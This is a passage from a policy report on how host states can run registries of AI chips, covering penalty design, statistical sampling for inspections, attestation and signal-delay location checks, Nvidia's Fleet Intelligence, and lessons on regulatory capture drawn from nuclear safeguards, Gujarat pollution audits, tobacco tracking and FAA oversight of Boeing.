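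Penalties should be heavy for lying or refusing to answer and light for a loss that the operator reports itself. If every missing chip brought a large fine, staff would copy the book figure into the count. A large operator whose count matches its books at exactly 40,000 chips every quarter deserves more suspicion than one that reports 39,550 and then finds most of the missing 450.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists fines and the seizure of illicit chips as responses to a violation, and compares them with collecting back taxes. The state can seize unlisted chips that inspectors find in a data hall, but not chips that have disappeared. Tax law offers a better model for missing chips. When a taxpayer's records are inadequate, many tax offices estimate the bill and leave the taxpayer to disprove it. A registry law could similarly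 presume that any chip still missing after the final deadline was exported without a permit. This presumption would be reasonable for a civil fine but too harsh for a criminal conviction, because companies sometimes lose equipment.

### What a host state can credibly threaten

A state that depends on an operator for investment can't credibly threaten to close the operator's data centre over 50 chips. Smaller penalties are more credible, especially if an official can impose them without asking the cabinet. The ministry could check each of the operator's shipments by hand instead of issuing import permits automatically, which would cause expensive delays. It could also withhold the receipt that the operator shows its bank, or publish the names of companies with overdue answers.

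To deter smuggling, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the profit. If an operator could make an extra US$10,000 on each diverted chip and expected the ministry to catch one diversion in four, the fine would have to be more than US$40,000 per chip, or US$2 million for 50 chips. A hyperscaler could easily afford that, though its headquarters would probably want to know why it was fined. A small neocloud might leave the country without paying. The state could guard against this by taking a refundable deposit when the company imports its chips.

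Operators can make threats too, such as threatening to build their next data centre in a neighbouring country. This threat would be weaker if the neighbours had similar rules, so host states have a reason to coordinate their penalties.

The host state's strongest threat is to send its evidence to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. An operator under US investigation could lose its chip supply and its loans. But the host state could not stop an American investigation, and other operators might become less willing to report honest losses. The ministry should take this step only when it has strong evidence of diversion, and should write the conditions into the law so that a minister can't use it as an improvised bargaining tool.

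### Losses that nobody can inspect

Sometimes the ministry will have no way to check a loss when it happens. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The sites were reportedly still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). On 15 September, AWS said it could not reactivate several of them (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline and that in the UAE the company could not recover data in one of its three availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept separate to contain failures.

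AWS's announcement covered its services and customers' data, not the condition of each chip. A server can be beyond repair while some of its chips still work. If a registry wrote off every chip in a damaged building, a dishonest operator could sell the ones that still worked. Continuing to list them all as present would make the national total too high.

The IAEA's accounting rules have an "other loss" category for theft and for material that an accident has made irretrievable. The loss is recorded as a removal with its own code, which keeps it separate from the unexplained difference. A chip registry could do the same but should start with a temporary status, such as "unreachable", and change it to "destroyed" only when there is evidence. About six months passed between the strikes and AWS's announcement, so an operator in that position would have filed two quarterly returns without knowing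 what it had lost. The ministry should suspend penalties during that time but still require the returns.

The best evidence will probably predate the damage. If the operator claims to have lost 3,400 chips in a hall where its last deposited inventory listed 3,000, it would need delivery records for the other 400. This comparison is possible only if the custodian keeps the deposit far from the data centre. Electricity readings from the weeks before the strike can show whether the claim is roughly plausible, and satellite images can show which buildings were hit. After a fire or flood, the ministry could also ask for the insurer's damage assessment, but standard property policies usually exclude war, so after an attack the insurer may not have made one.

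When people can safely enter the site, the salvage company should record the serial number of every chip it recovers. The ministry should permanently keep the serial numbers of the unrecovered chips on a watch list and ask the manufacturer to report any of those chips that later come in for repair. If a chip reported as destroyed turned up at a repair centre in another country, that would be good reason to reopen the whole claim.

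## Checking that the recorded chips exist

An operator's books can balance and match its suppliers' invoices even if some of its chips are gone, so someone has to look at the machines. A ministry with three or four inspectors can't look at all of them. It has to check a sample and work out how much it can conclude from that sample.

### How many chips to check

IAEA inspectors have the same problem with fuel rods and drums of uranium. They use this approximation:

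n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of chips the operator declares, and d is the number of missing chips the ministry wants to be able to detect. β (beta) is the risk the ministry accepts that the sample will include none of the missing chips. The result, n, is the number of chips to check.

If inspectors check n chips out of N at random, the chance that the sample leaves out any given missing chip is 1 − n/N. The chance that it leaves out all d missing chips is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The true chance is slightly lower, so inspectors who use the approximation check slightly more chips than necessary.

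The invented operator in the ledger had 40,000 chips on its books. If the ministry accepts a 5% risk and wants to detect 400 missing chips:

40,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/400)) ≈ 299

| Chips missing | Share of the total | Checks at 5% risk | Checks at 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 10% | 30 | 17 |
| 400 | 1% | 299 | 161 |
| 40 | 0.1% | 2,887 | 1,578 |
| 8 | 0.02% | 12,494 | 7,290 |

For a 5% risk of overlooking missing chips, an official can estimate the sample size by dividing 3 by the share missing, so detecting a 1% gap takes about 300 checks. If inspectors find all 299 chips in the sample, others may still be missing, but if 400 or more were missing, the sample would very probably have included at least one of them.

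A small agency might accept a 20% risk of overlooking missing chips and check only 161 chips. If it draws a new sample the next year and the same chips are still missing, the chance of overlooking them both times is 20% × 20%, or 4%.

Detecting a 1% gap at a small operator with 6,000 chips takes 293 checks, almost as many as at the company with 40,000. The country imagined earlier, with three hyperscalers and fifteen smaller companies, would therefore need eighteen samples of nearly the same size.

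Suppose two inspectors can together check 20 chips an hour. A sample of 299 would take them about two days per company, or about 36 days for all eighteen, which is manageable. The larger sample needed to detect a 0.1% gap would take 18 days per company and 324 days in all, more than a working year. The ministry should use the larger sample only for one or two companies with unexplained differences in their books. At the other companies, it could easily miss the loss of a few hundred chips, worth several million dollars, and would have to rely on the operator's own full count to find it.

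### Why the ministry must draw the sample

If the operator chooses the 299 chips, it can choose ones it knows are there, so the result is no evidence that the other 39,701 exist. Having an inspector walk through the hall and pick racks "at random" is not much better, because people tend to pick racks that are easy to reach.

The operator should file its signed inventory first. The ministry then numbers the rows, draws a sample with a random number generator and keeps the sample secret until the inspectors arrive. If a sampled chip is away for repair, the inspectors should ask for the workshop's receipt and refuse any substitute.

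This kind of sample can only detect listed chips that are missing from the building. To find undeclared chips, inspectors also have to pick a few dozen machines in the hall and look for them on the list. Financial auditors do both when they check a warehouse.

Even one unexplained missing chip is serious. If 1 chip in a sample of 299 is missing, the best estimate is that about 134 of the 40,000 are missing, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to more than 700. The ministry should order a full recount instead of fining the company for one chip.

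### Why checking whole racks changes the sums

Checking every chip in a few racks saves inspectors time, but it may reveal less than checking the same number of chips chosen at random from all the racks. Suppose each of the invented operator's 1,250 racks holds four servers with eight chips each, or 32 chips in total. Inspecting ten racks would cover 320 chips, but would leave the other 1,240 racks unchecked.

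It is large enough if the missing chips came from all over the building. With 400 chips missing at random, ten racks would include at least one of the gaps about 96% of the time. But if the operator had emptied 12 whole racks (384 chips), the chance of choosing one of them would be much lower:

1 − (1 − 10/1,250)^12 ≈ 9%

The inspectors would need to check 277 racks to raise this to 95%. N and d in the formula have to count the units in which hardware disappears, and people who steal or sell AI hardware usually move whole servers.

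Inspectors can see a missing rack without opening anything, so they should first walk through the building and count every rack and server. At ten seconds a rack, counting 1,250 racks takes about three and a half hours. The inspectors can then check the 299 chips drawn individually from the list, which would be spread over roughly 266 racks.

### Five ways to check a chip

Avellar and Grunewald rated how reliably several methods would detect a violation by opponents ranging from small brokers to state-backed companies. The ratings are their own judgement, since nobody has tested the methods side by side. The other entries in this table apply when a host state is checking hardware on its own territory.

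| Method | Rating | Cost to a host state | Skill needed | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial numbers on site | High | About two days for two inspectors per company | Recognising the hardware | A label may not match the machine |
| Attestation | Not rated separately | Low after setup | A security engineer | The chip has to be running |
| Video directed by an inspector | Medium | A few hours | Recognising the hardware on a screen | The video may not be genuine |
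| Short-notice return | High | Secure storage, a test bench and some lost rent | A hardware technician | Practical for only a few chips |
| Signal delay | High | Low if the manufacturer runs it | Network engineers | Gives only a rough location |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, was stricter, requiring a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and location estimates from signal delay passed. Video and mail-in inspections both failed on security. Avellar and Grunewald, however, rate mail-in inspection as highly as a visit. A ministry should probably use it only as a supplement until someone has tried it.

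CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. But CSET was studying American enforcement abroad, where an inspection may require an international flight. A Malaysian official can drive to a data centre in Johor, so inspections should be better value for a host state than they were in CSET's simulations.

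### On-site inspection

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that before the visit, the company send the inspectors its inventory, a map of its racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet them. On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, then find the selected machines and compare their serial numbers with the inventory. They photograph each machine with the time and location embedded in the image, and save a copy of the matching inventory record. Their report lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

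Inspectors need some training, but they don't have to be engineers. They should be able to tell an eight-GPU server from an ordinary one and know where the manufacturer puts its labels. The GPUs are inside the server, and opening it usually means switching it off, so inspectors would normally read the server's label and then ask staff to display the chips' serial numbers on a screen.

A 2026 US indictment alleges that inspectors were shown replica servers in place of equipment that had gone to China. Labels alone therefore don't prove that a server is real. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for tampering, confirm that the equipment works, and use attestation when they need stronger proof.

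Unreliable checks also require a larger sample. If inspectors recognised only half of the false machines they inspected, they would need to check 597 chips instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding a gap of 400. A small inspectorate can save more time by making its checks more reliable than by making them faster.

### Attestation

In attestation, a chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The inspector supplies a new random number, and the chip signs it together with measurements of its own software. Because the number is new, the signature cannot have been made in advance. The inspector then uses the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature.

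The ministry also has to know which machine produced the answer. The inspector should therefore have the operator's technician run the check from the console of the selected server, then compare the chip's identity with the inventory. Once a security engineer has written the procedure, an ordinary inspector could follow it.

Stored chips can't respond to a test until they are installed, so the inspector could choose a few and have staff install them in a test server. This takes much longer than reading a label. Machines rented to customers are also hard to check, because the customer may control all the software. The operator could allow for these checks in its contracts, or the inspector could wait until the rental ends.

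### Directed video and short-notice returns

In a directed video inspection, an employee of the operator carries a camera through the data centre and follows the inspector's instructions. The inspector might ask the employee to show a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald recommend an encrypted video link that the inspector controls, with signed times and locations in the recording. They worry about AI-generated video, which can now be made in real time.

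For a host state, this method's main advantage is speed. An inspector could use it to follow up a discrepancy the same afternoon, or to look inside a distant storeroom that does not justify a trip. A ministry that could send someone within an hour or two should usually do that instead.

In a return request, the ministry picks a serial number and gives the operator 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to an office, so inspectors don't have to travel. If the chip arrives on time, it was probably not in another country when the request was made. Avellar and Grunewald designed this method for American officials, who would receive chips at embassies and would first need a registry to pick serial numbers from. A host state with a registry could receive the chips at one of its own offices.

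The office would need secure storage and a technician who could test the chip. The operator would lose about US$770 in rent if an eight-chip server were out of service for two days, at US$2 an hour per chip. Newer hardware is harder to send because the GPUs in a 72-chip Blackwell rack sit on trays of four, and the operator would probably have to send the whole tray. The ministry would then be responsible for equipment worth well over US$100,000.

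If the operator with 40,000 chips had to produce 20 of them each year, chosen at random, there would be only an 18% chance of the sample including one of 400 missing chips. The chance would rise to 88% if 4,000 were missing. No company could know in advance which chips it would have to produce.

### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip's distance from a computer at a known location, called a landmark server, limits how quickly it can reply to a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

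Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. That rules out China but not Singapore. If the reply is signed, it also shows which chip sent it.

A slow reply to a network message, or ping, does not prove that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, as Erich Grunewald points out in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The reply time sets a maximum distance but does not give an exact location. Using several landmarks can narrow the area. In an earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne judged the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

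CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. This is a particular problem for Malaysia because some of Johor's data centres are less than 20 miles from Singapore, so a chip could cross the border without a clear change in its estimated location.

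The method is cheap for a large manufacturer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under US$1 million and that a landmark network would cost US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year. Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. At that price, a network of 500 would cost US$5,000 to US$25,000 per server each year. A host state could afford several landmarks of its own, but the chips would respond to them only if the manufacturer cooperated.

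A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require manufacturers to provide location verification for exported AI chips. It passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

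Even with better accuracy, signal delay can't locate a chip in transit or in a warehouse, and it doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. A host state needs allocation and billing records to tell which it is serving.

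### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips to most of the companies that a registry would cover, and its Fleet Intelligence tool now checks many of those chips. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it called the service optional and emphasised that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States.

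The announcement came as Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors, along with information about the rest of the server and its network. It can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so a ministry's engineer could check what it collects.

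Fleet Intelligence also checks the chips' identity, daily or on demand. Each chip signs measurements of its software, and the agent sends them to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, this check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The tool can monitor H100s but not check their identity, so it could not verify any of the invented operator's 40,000 chips. An early version of location checking has worked on H100s, which suggests that the older hardware can do more than the tool currently supports.

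Officials should be most cautious about the tool's location data. According to version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine's location appears as "Unassigned" until the user places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, so the recorded location is the operator's own statement. Nvidia has confirmed that it is also developing location checks based on communication delays between a machine and Nvidia's servers, which would be much better evidence. An official who receives a Fleet Intelligence report should ask whether its locations were entered by the operator or measured.

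Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is still small, since Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs.

### Whether host regulators get the data

Nvidia designed the requirement to support audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its announcement does not mention giving host governments access to the data, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside its audits. A host government should assume that it will not receive any data automatically.

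The regulator can still get the data from operators. The user guide for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool explains how to download the inventory as a spreadsheet, so a permit condition could require every company that uses the tool to file that spreadsheet each quarter. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and the extra work would be small. Because anyone can edit a spreadsheet, an inspector should occasionally watch the operator download a new copy and compare it with the one it filed. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but users can change that period, so the condition should also forbid them to shorten it.

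### Whose evidence it is

Fleet Intelligence is partly independent of the operator. A successful attestation is good evidence that a particular Nvidia chip exists and was running that day, because the operator would find it very hard to produce one without the chip. But the operator decides which machines to enrol. If 38,000 of its 40,000 chips appear in the tool, the other 2,000 may be in boxes, switched off, too old for attestation or gone.

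The ministry also comes to rely on Nvidia, which makes the chips, holds the reference values and runs the service that determines whether a chip passes. Nvidia earns its money by selling to the companies it is checking. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, despite the reported gap of 50,000 GPUs. It may have had good reasons for that conclusion, but a host state had no way to examine them.

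For a weak regulator, relying on two companies is still better than relying on one. An operator that kept listing chips it had sold would have to explain why they no longer appeared in Nvidia's tool. Nvidia would risk its export licences if it helped deceive BIS. The requirement also applies to neoclouds, which are probably riskier than hyperscalers.

Nvidia's reports leave out the American hyperscalers, Google's own chips and Chinese chips. A ministry should therefore count an Nvidia report as a second source for the machines it covers, but still include those machines in the sample for on-site inspection. The ministry might reasonably accept the higher 20% risk at a company whose chips all attest every day, and spend the time saved on companies whose chips can't.

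### How the IAEA uses operators' instruments at Rokkasho

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with instruments that belong to the company they are inspecting. Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. At full capacity it would process 800 tonnes of fuel a year and produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% uncertainty in the plant's accounts, which is usual for reprocessing, would amount to about 80 kilograms a year, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The IAEA can't rely on the annual accounts alone, so it also monitors the plutonium as it moves through the plant.

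Much of the nuclear material is dissolved in liquid, in tanks behind thick concrete. The operator measures the liquid through tubes that it needs to run the plant. Giving the inspectors a complete second set would have been expensive, so the IAEA uses some of the operator's equipment and authenticates the data. The IAEA defines authentication as making sure that information comes from the stated source and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced it.

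Before the plant handled any fuel, inspectors compared the pipes and tanks with the plant's drawings while they could still reach them, and watched the operator measure how the liquid level in important tanks related to volume. At the most important tanks, the IAEA connected its own pressure sensors to the operator's tubes, so it did not have to take those readings from the operator's computers. It relies more on the operator's signals for other tanks, but can check those signals against each other because liquid that leaves one tank should arrive in the next. Seals show whether anyone has opened the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors also have liquid samples analysed at an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japan's own nuclear inspectors.

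### What would carry over to telemetry

A ministry could follow the IAEA in collecting data as close to the source as possible. For a GPU, that means keeping the chip's signed message, not just a spreadsheet showing that the chip passed. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the signature covers the chip's identity and software, but the power and utilisation readings come from the agent on the operator's server. The ministry should therefore treat those readings as evidence from the operator, even though they arrive through Nvidia.

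Inspectors could also attest a sample of chips when a new data hall opens and record where each one is, which would give them a reliable starting point for later visits. Malaysia could do this for most of its industry, because most of its approved capacity is not yet running.

The ministry also needs at least one instrument that the operator doesn't control. The cheapest is probably an electricity meter that the utility installs and seals on the cables supplying an AI hall. Inspectors could compare its readings with the total power shown in the servers' telemetry. For a stronger test, they could ask the operator to run a demanding program on 1,000 idle H100s for 15 minutes. Both readings should rise by several hundred kilowatts at the same time. If only the telemetry rises, the inspectors should check those machines in person.

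Servers are easier to remove than Rokkasho's plutonium, which has to pass through known pipes and heavily guarded exits. Servers can leave through a data hall's loading dock, and a chip that sent a valid signature in the morning could be on a lorry by evening. Daily attestation would reveal that the chip had stopped sending signatures, but someone at the ministry would have to notice and ask where it was.

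## Keeping auditors and regulators independent of operators

None of these checks will work if the official who finds a missing server decides not to report it. This can happen without a bribe. Regulatory capture often begins when a small agency accepts badly needed help from the operators it regulates.

### How capture happens without bribery

Suppose a large operator offers a registry office with four staff the spreadsheet it already uses, and the office adopts the columns as the national reporting form. The spreadsheet covers only servers "in production", so it has no place for chips in boxes or at a repair workshop. Although nobody has lied, the registry will now omit such chips at every company in the country.

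The operator then offers to train the four officials. They need the training, but a company they are supposed to inspect will be teaching them what a normal data centre looks like, including how many missing chips are normal. The operator may also supply free software for filing returns. After a few years, the office may be unable to search its own records without it.

Officials who know AI hardware are valuable to operators, which can pay far more than a ministry. An official who hopes for a job with an operator has a reason to avoid quarrels with it, even if it has promised nothing. An operator can also threaten to build its next data centre in another country. Malaysia depends heavily on data centre investment, so officials there would probably feel this pressure without an explicit threat.

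| Route to capture | Warning sign | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator defines the data fields | The official form matches one company's spreadsheet, or never shows a chip in storage | The ministry writes the form and tests it on an importer, a warehouse and a neocloud |
| Operator trains the officials | Operators pay for most of the staff's training days | Training from at least two competing operators, plus a university or foreign regulator |
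| Operator hires the officials | Officials join companies they inspected, having found little there in their last year | A paid waiting period, and a new inspector for each company every year or two |
| Operator supplies the software | Staff have to call the supplier to learn how many chips are in one city | A full copy in an ordinary format, which staff use to answer test questions every quarter |
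| Operator threatens to invest elsewhere | The ministry waives deadlines or fines after meetings about investment | Penalties fixed in advance, a public log of meetings, and a registry outside the investment ministry |

All of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, an inspector may find few problems at a company because it has few. The safeguards also cost money, and an agency with four staff can't easily pay one of them not to work for a year. It may have to settle for barring former officials from dealing with the registry on behalf of a new employer. It should still be willing to hire people from operators, since people who have managed an inventory know best how inventories go wrong.

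### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, highly polluting plants must file a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about US$480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

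Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
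- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

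Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

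The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

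The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because honest reports were likely to bring them serious penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it ordered the plant's disconnection or threatened to close it over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 1.5 times over.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also caution that results might weaken over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimate the cost at about US$1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and very tentatively estimate the benefits at US$7,300.

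### What Gujarat's reforms would do for a chip registry

An auditor hired by an operator to count its chips has the same reason to be lenient as one hired by a factory to measure its waste water. Back-checks should work even better for chips than for factory emissions, which change from day to day, so that two honest readings can differ. A chip with a given serial number is either there or it isn't, and if it left between the two visits, the operator should have a removal record.

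Suppose an auditor can't find five of the 299 chips in a sample and reports them all as present. If the ministry back-checks a random 20% of the sample, the chance that it will include at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

An auditor who did this at three companies would escape detection only about 3.5% of the time, so a firm that hoped to keep auditing would have good reason not to do it.

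Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to try this because pollution varies enough by itself, but it would suit a data hall well. The ministry could arrange with one senior manager to move a server the night before an audit, then check whether the auditor noticed.

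Other parts of the reform would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a host state might have only three or four with any knowledge of AI servers, and some of them may already earn large fees from the operators. Random assignment among so few auditors gives little protection if they all want the same clients. Engineering colleges did the back-checks in Gujarat, and their certification kept them from competing for the audits they were checking. A university engineering department could do the back-checks for chips.

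The reform also did nothing about plants that didn't file. In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit, in some cases because they considered themselves exempt. Even with perfectly honest auditors, a registry could have no information about a neocloud that never submits a list.

India's national government adopted part of this approach in August 2025. Its new rules assign registered environmental auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). They also bar auditors from projects where they have personal, financial or professional links, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled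 fund so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. The Gujarat researchers would probably agree, because they warn that random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a real audit. A ministry that can afford only some of the reforms should start with the fund and the back-checks together, since auditors could pocket the higher pay if nobody checked their work.

### Codentify, the tobacco industry's tracking system

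Tobacco companies went much further than choosing their own auditors when they built a tracking system and tried to persuade governments to adopt it. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) reconstructs the campaign from leaked company documents, patents and other public records.

By one estimate, a third of exported cigarettes in the 1990s ended up on the illegal market. Courts and governments found that large manufacturers had been involved, and in 2004 Philip Morris International settled a smuggling case with the European Union. Three months later it filed a patent for Codentify, a system that prints a 12-character code on each pack at the factory. In 2010 Philip Morris licensed it for free to its three main rivals, and the four companies promoted it to governments together.

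According to company documents, it was important that Codentify look independent. The manufacturers set up an association in Zurich, which offered governments "full" control in its brochure but did not mention who had developed the system. When Kenya invited bids for a tracking system in 2012, British American Tobacco didn't bid. According to the leaked documents, it worked through a Danish company, FractureCode, and drafted a letter of protest about the tender for FractureCode to send. In 2016 the association sold Codentify to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Inexto's managing director and two other senior staff had worked for Philip Morris and were among Codentify's inventors. Philip Morris later said it had transferred all the Codentify trademarks to Inexto.

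The industry also paid for training, research and conferences. Philip Morris gave Interpol, the international police organisation, €15 million in 2012 to work with the Zurich association. Officials who attended the training and conferences would have heard a lot about counterfeit cigarettes, although these made up only about 5% to 8% of the illegal market in most of the data. The big manufacturers' own products made up roughly 60% to 70%.

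Gilmore and colleagues could not see the contracts between the companies, so some of the relationships remain unclear. The industry claimed that over 100 countries used Codentify, but it is hard to say how well it worked. Plenty of genuine cigarettes still reached the illegal market, and nobody knows how many would have done so without it. Kenya chose an independent supplier, and its government reported that legal sales rose 49% and tobacco tax revenue 20% between 2013 and 2015. There was no comparison country, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

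Governments had seen the danger by 2012, when they agreed on WHO's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*. The protocol requires each country to control its own tracking system and set or approve the data format. A country may not delegate its obligations to the industry, and its officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. The industry can still pay for the system, and it supplies much of the data because manufacturers and importers must record where and when each product was made and whom they sold it to.

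For chips, this division of work is the most useful part of the protocol. Operators can supply serial numbers and pay the bills, while the state writes the form and runs the registry. The protocol's limit on contact would be too strict, since a small ministry will have to ask operators many questions. There is also no evidence that Microsoft or Amazon has a history like the tobacco companies', and a host state shouldn't treat them as if they did.

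A ministry that receives a free tracking tool should ask who owns it, who else pays its supplier and what the supplier would lose if the tool found a problem. Gilmore and colleagues warn against rules that would make officials search patent registers for the answers. A weak ministry could instead require each bidder to declare its income from chip makers and operators, and cancel the contract if the declaration proves false.

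### Boeing and a strong regulator

Some of the danger in delegation remains even when the regulator is experienced. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more technical knowledge than any registry office is likely to have, yet it lets Boeing employees do part of its certification work, including issuing the certificates new aircraft need before they can fly.

Flight control software called MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing inappropriately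 influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, but this did not solve every problem with its oversight. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's processes for finding and fixing problems on Boeing's production lines were not effective.

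The FAA then returned the work to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to spend more time on the production lines. In July 2026, after eight months of data, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reported that the results of Boeing's checks and the FAA's had been comparable. The FAA was judging its own arrangement, but it could compare Boeing's results with its own.

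Certifying flight software is much harder than counting chips, so a registry could delegate counting with less risk. The FAA's lack of understanding is a closer parallel than its delegation. A ministry may receive a complete inventory and not realise that Oracle and Amazon mean different things by "decommissioned". It would also be less likely than the FAA to discover a mistake, because a plane crash is public, while a server's removal from a data centre may go unnoticed.

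A registry could adapt the alternating-weeks comparison quite cheaply. For the first six months, the ministry could randomly assign half of an operator's data halls to its own inspectors and half to the operator's staff, then compare how many discrepancies each group reported. If the inspectors found ten missing chips per 10,000 and the operator's staff found one, the operator would not be ready to count alone. Assigning halls at random and announcing the assignments only on the day would be better than alternating weeks, because the operator could prepare for weeks it knew about.

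### Ghana's monitoring contractor

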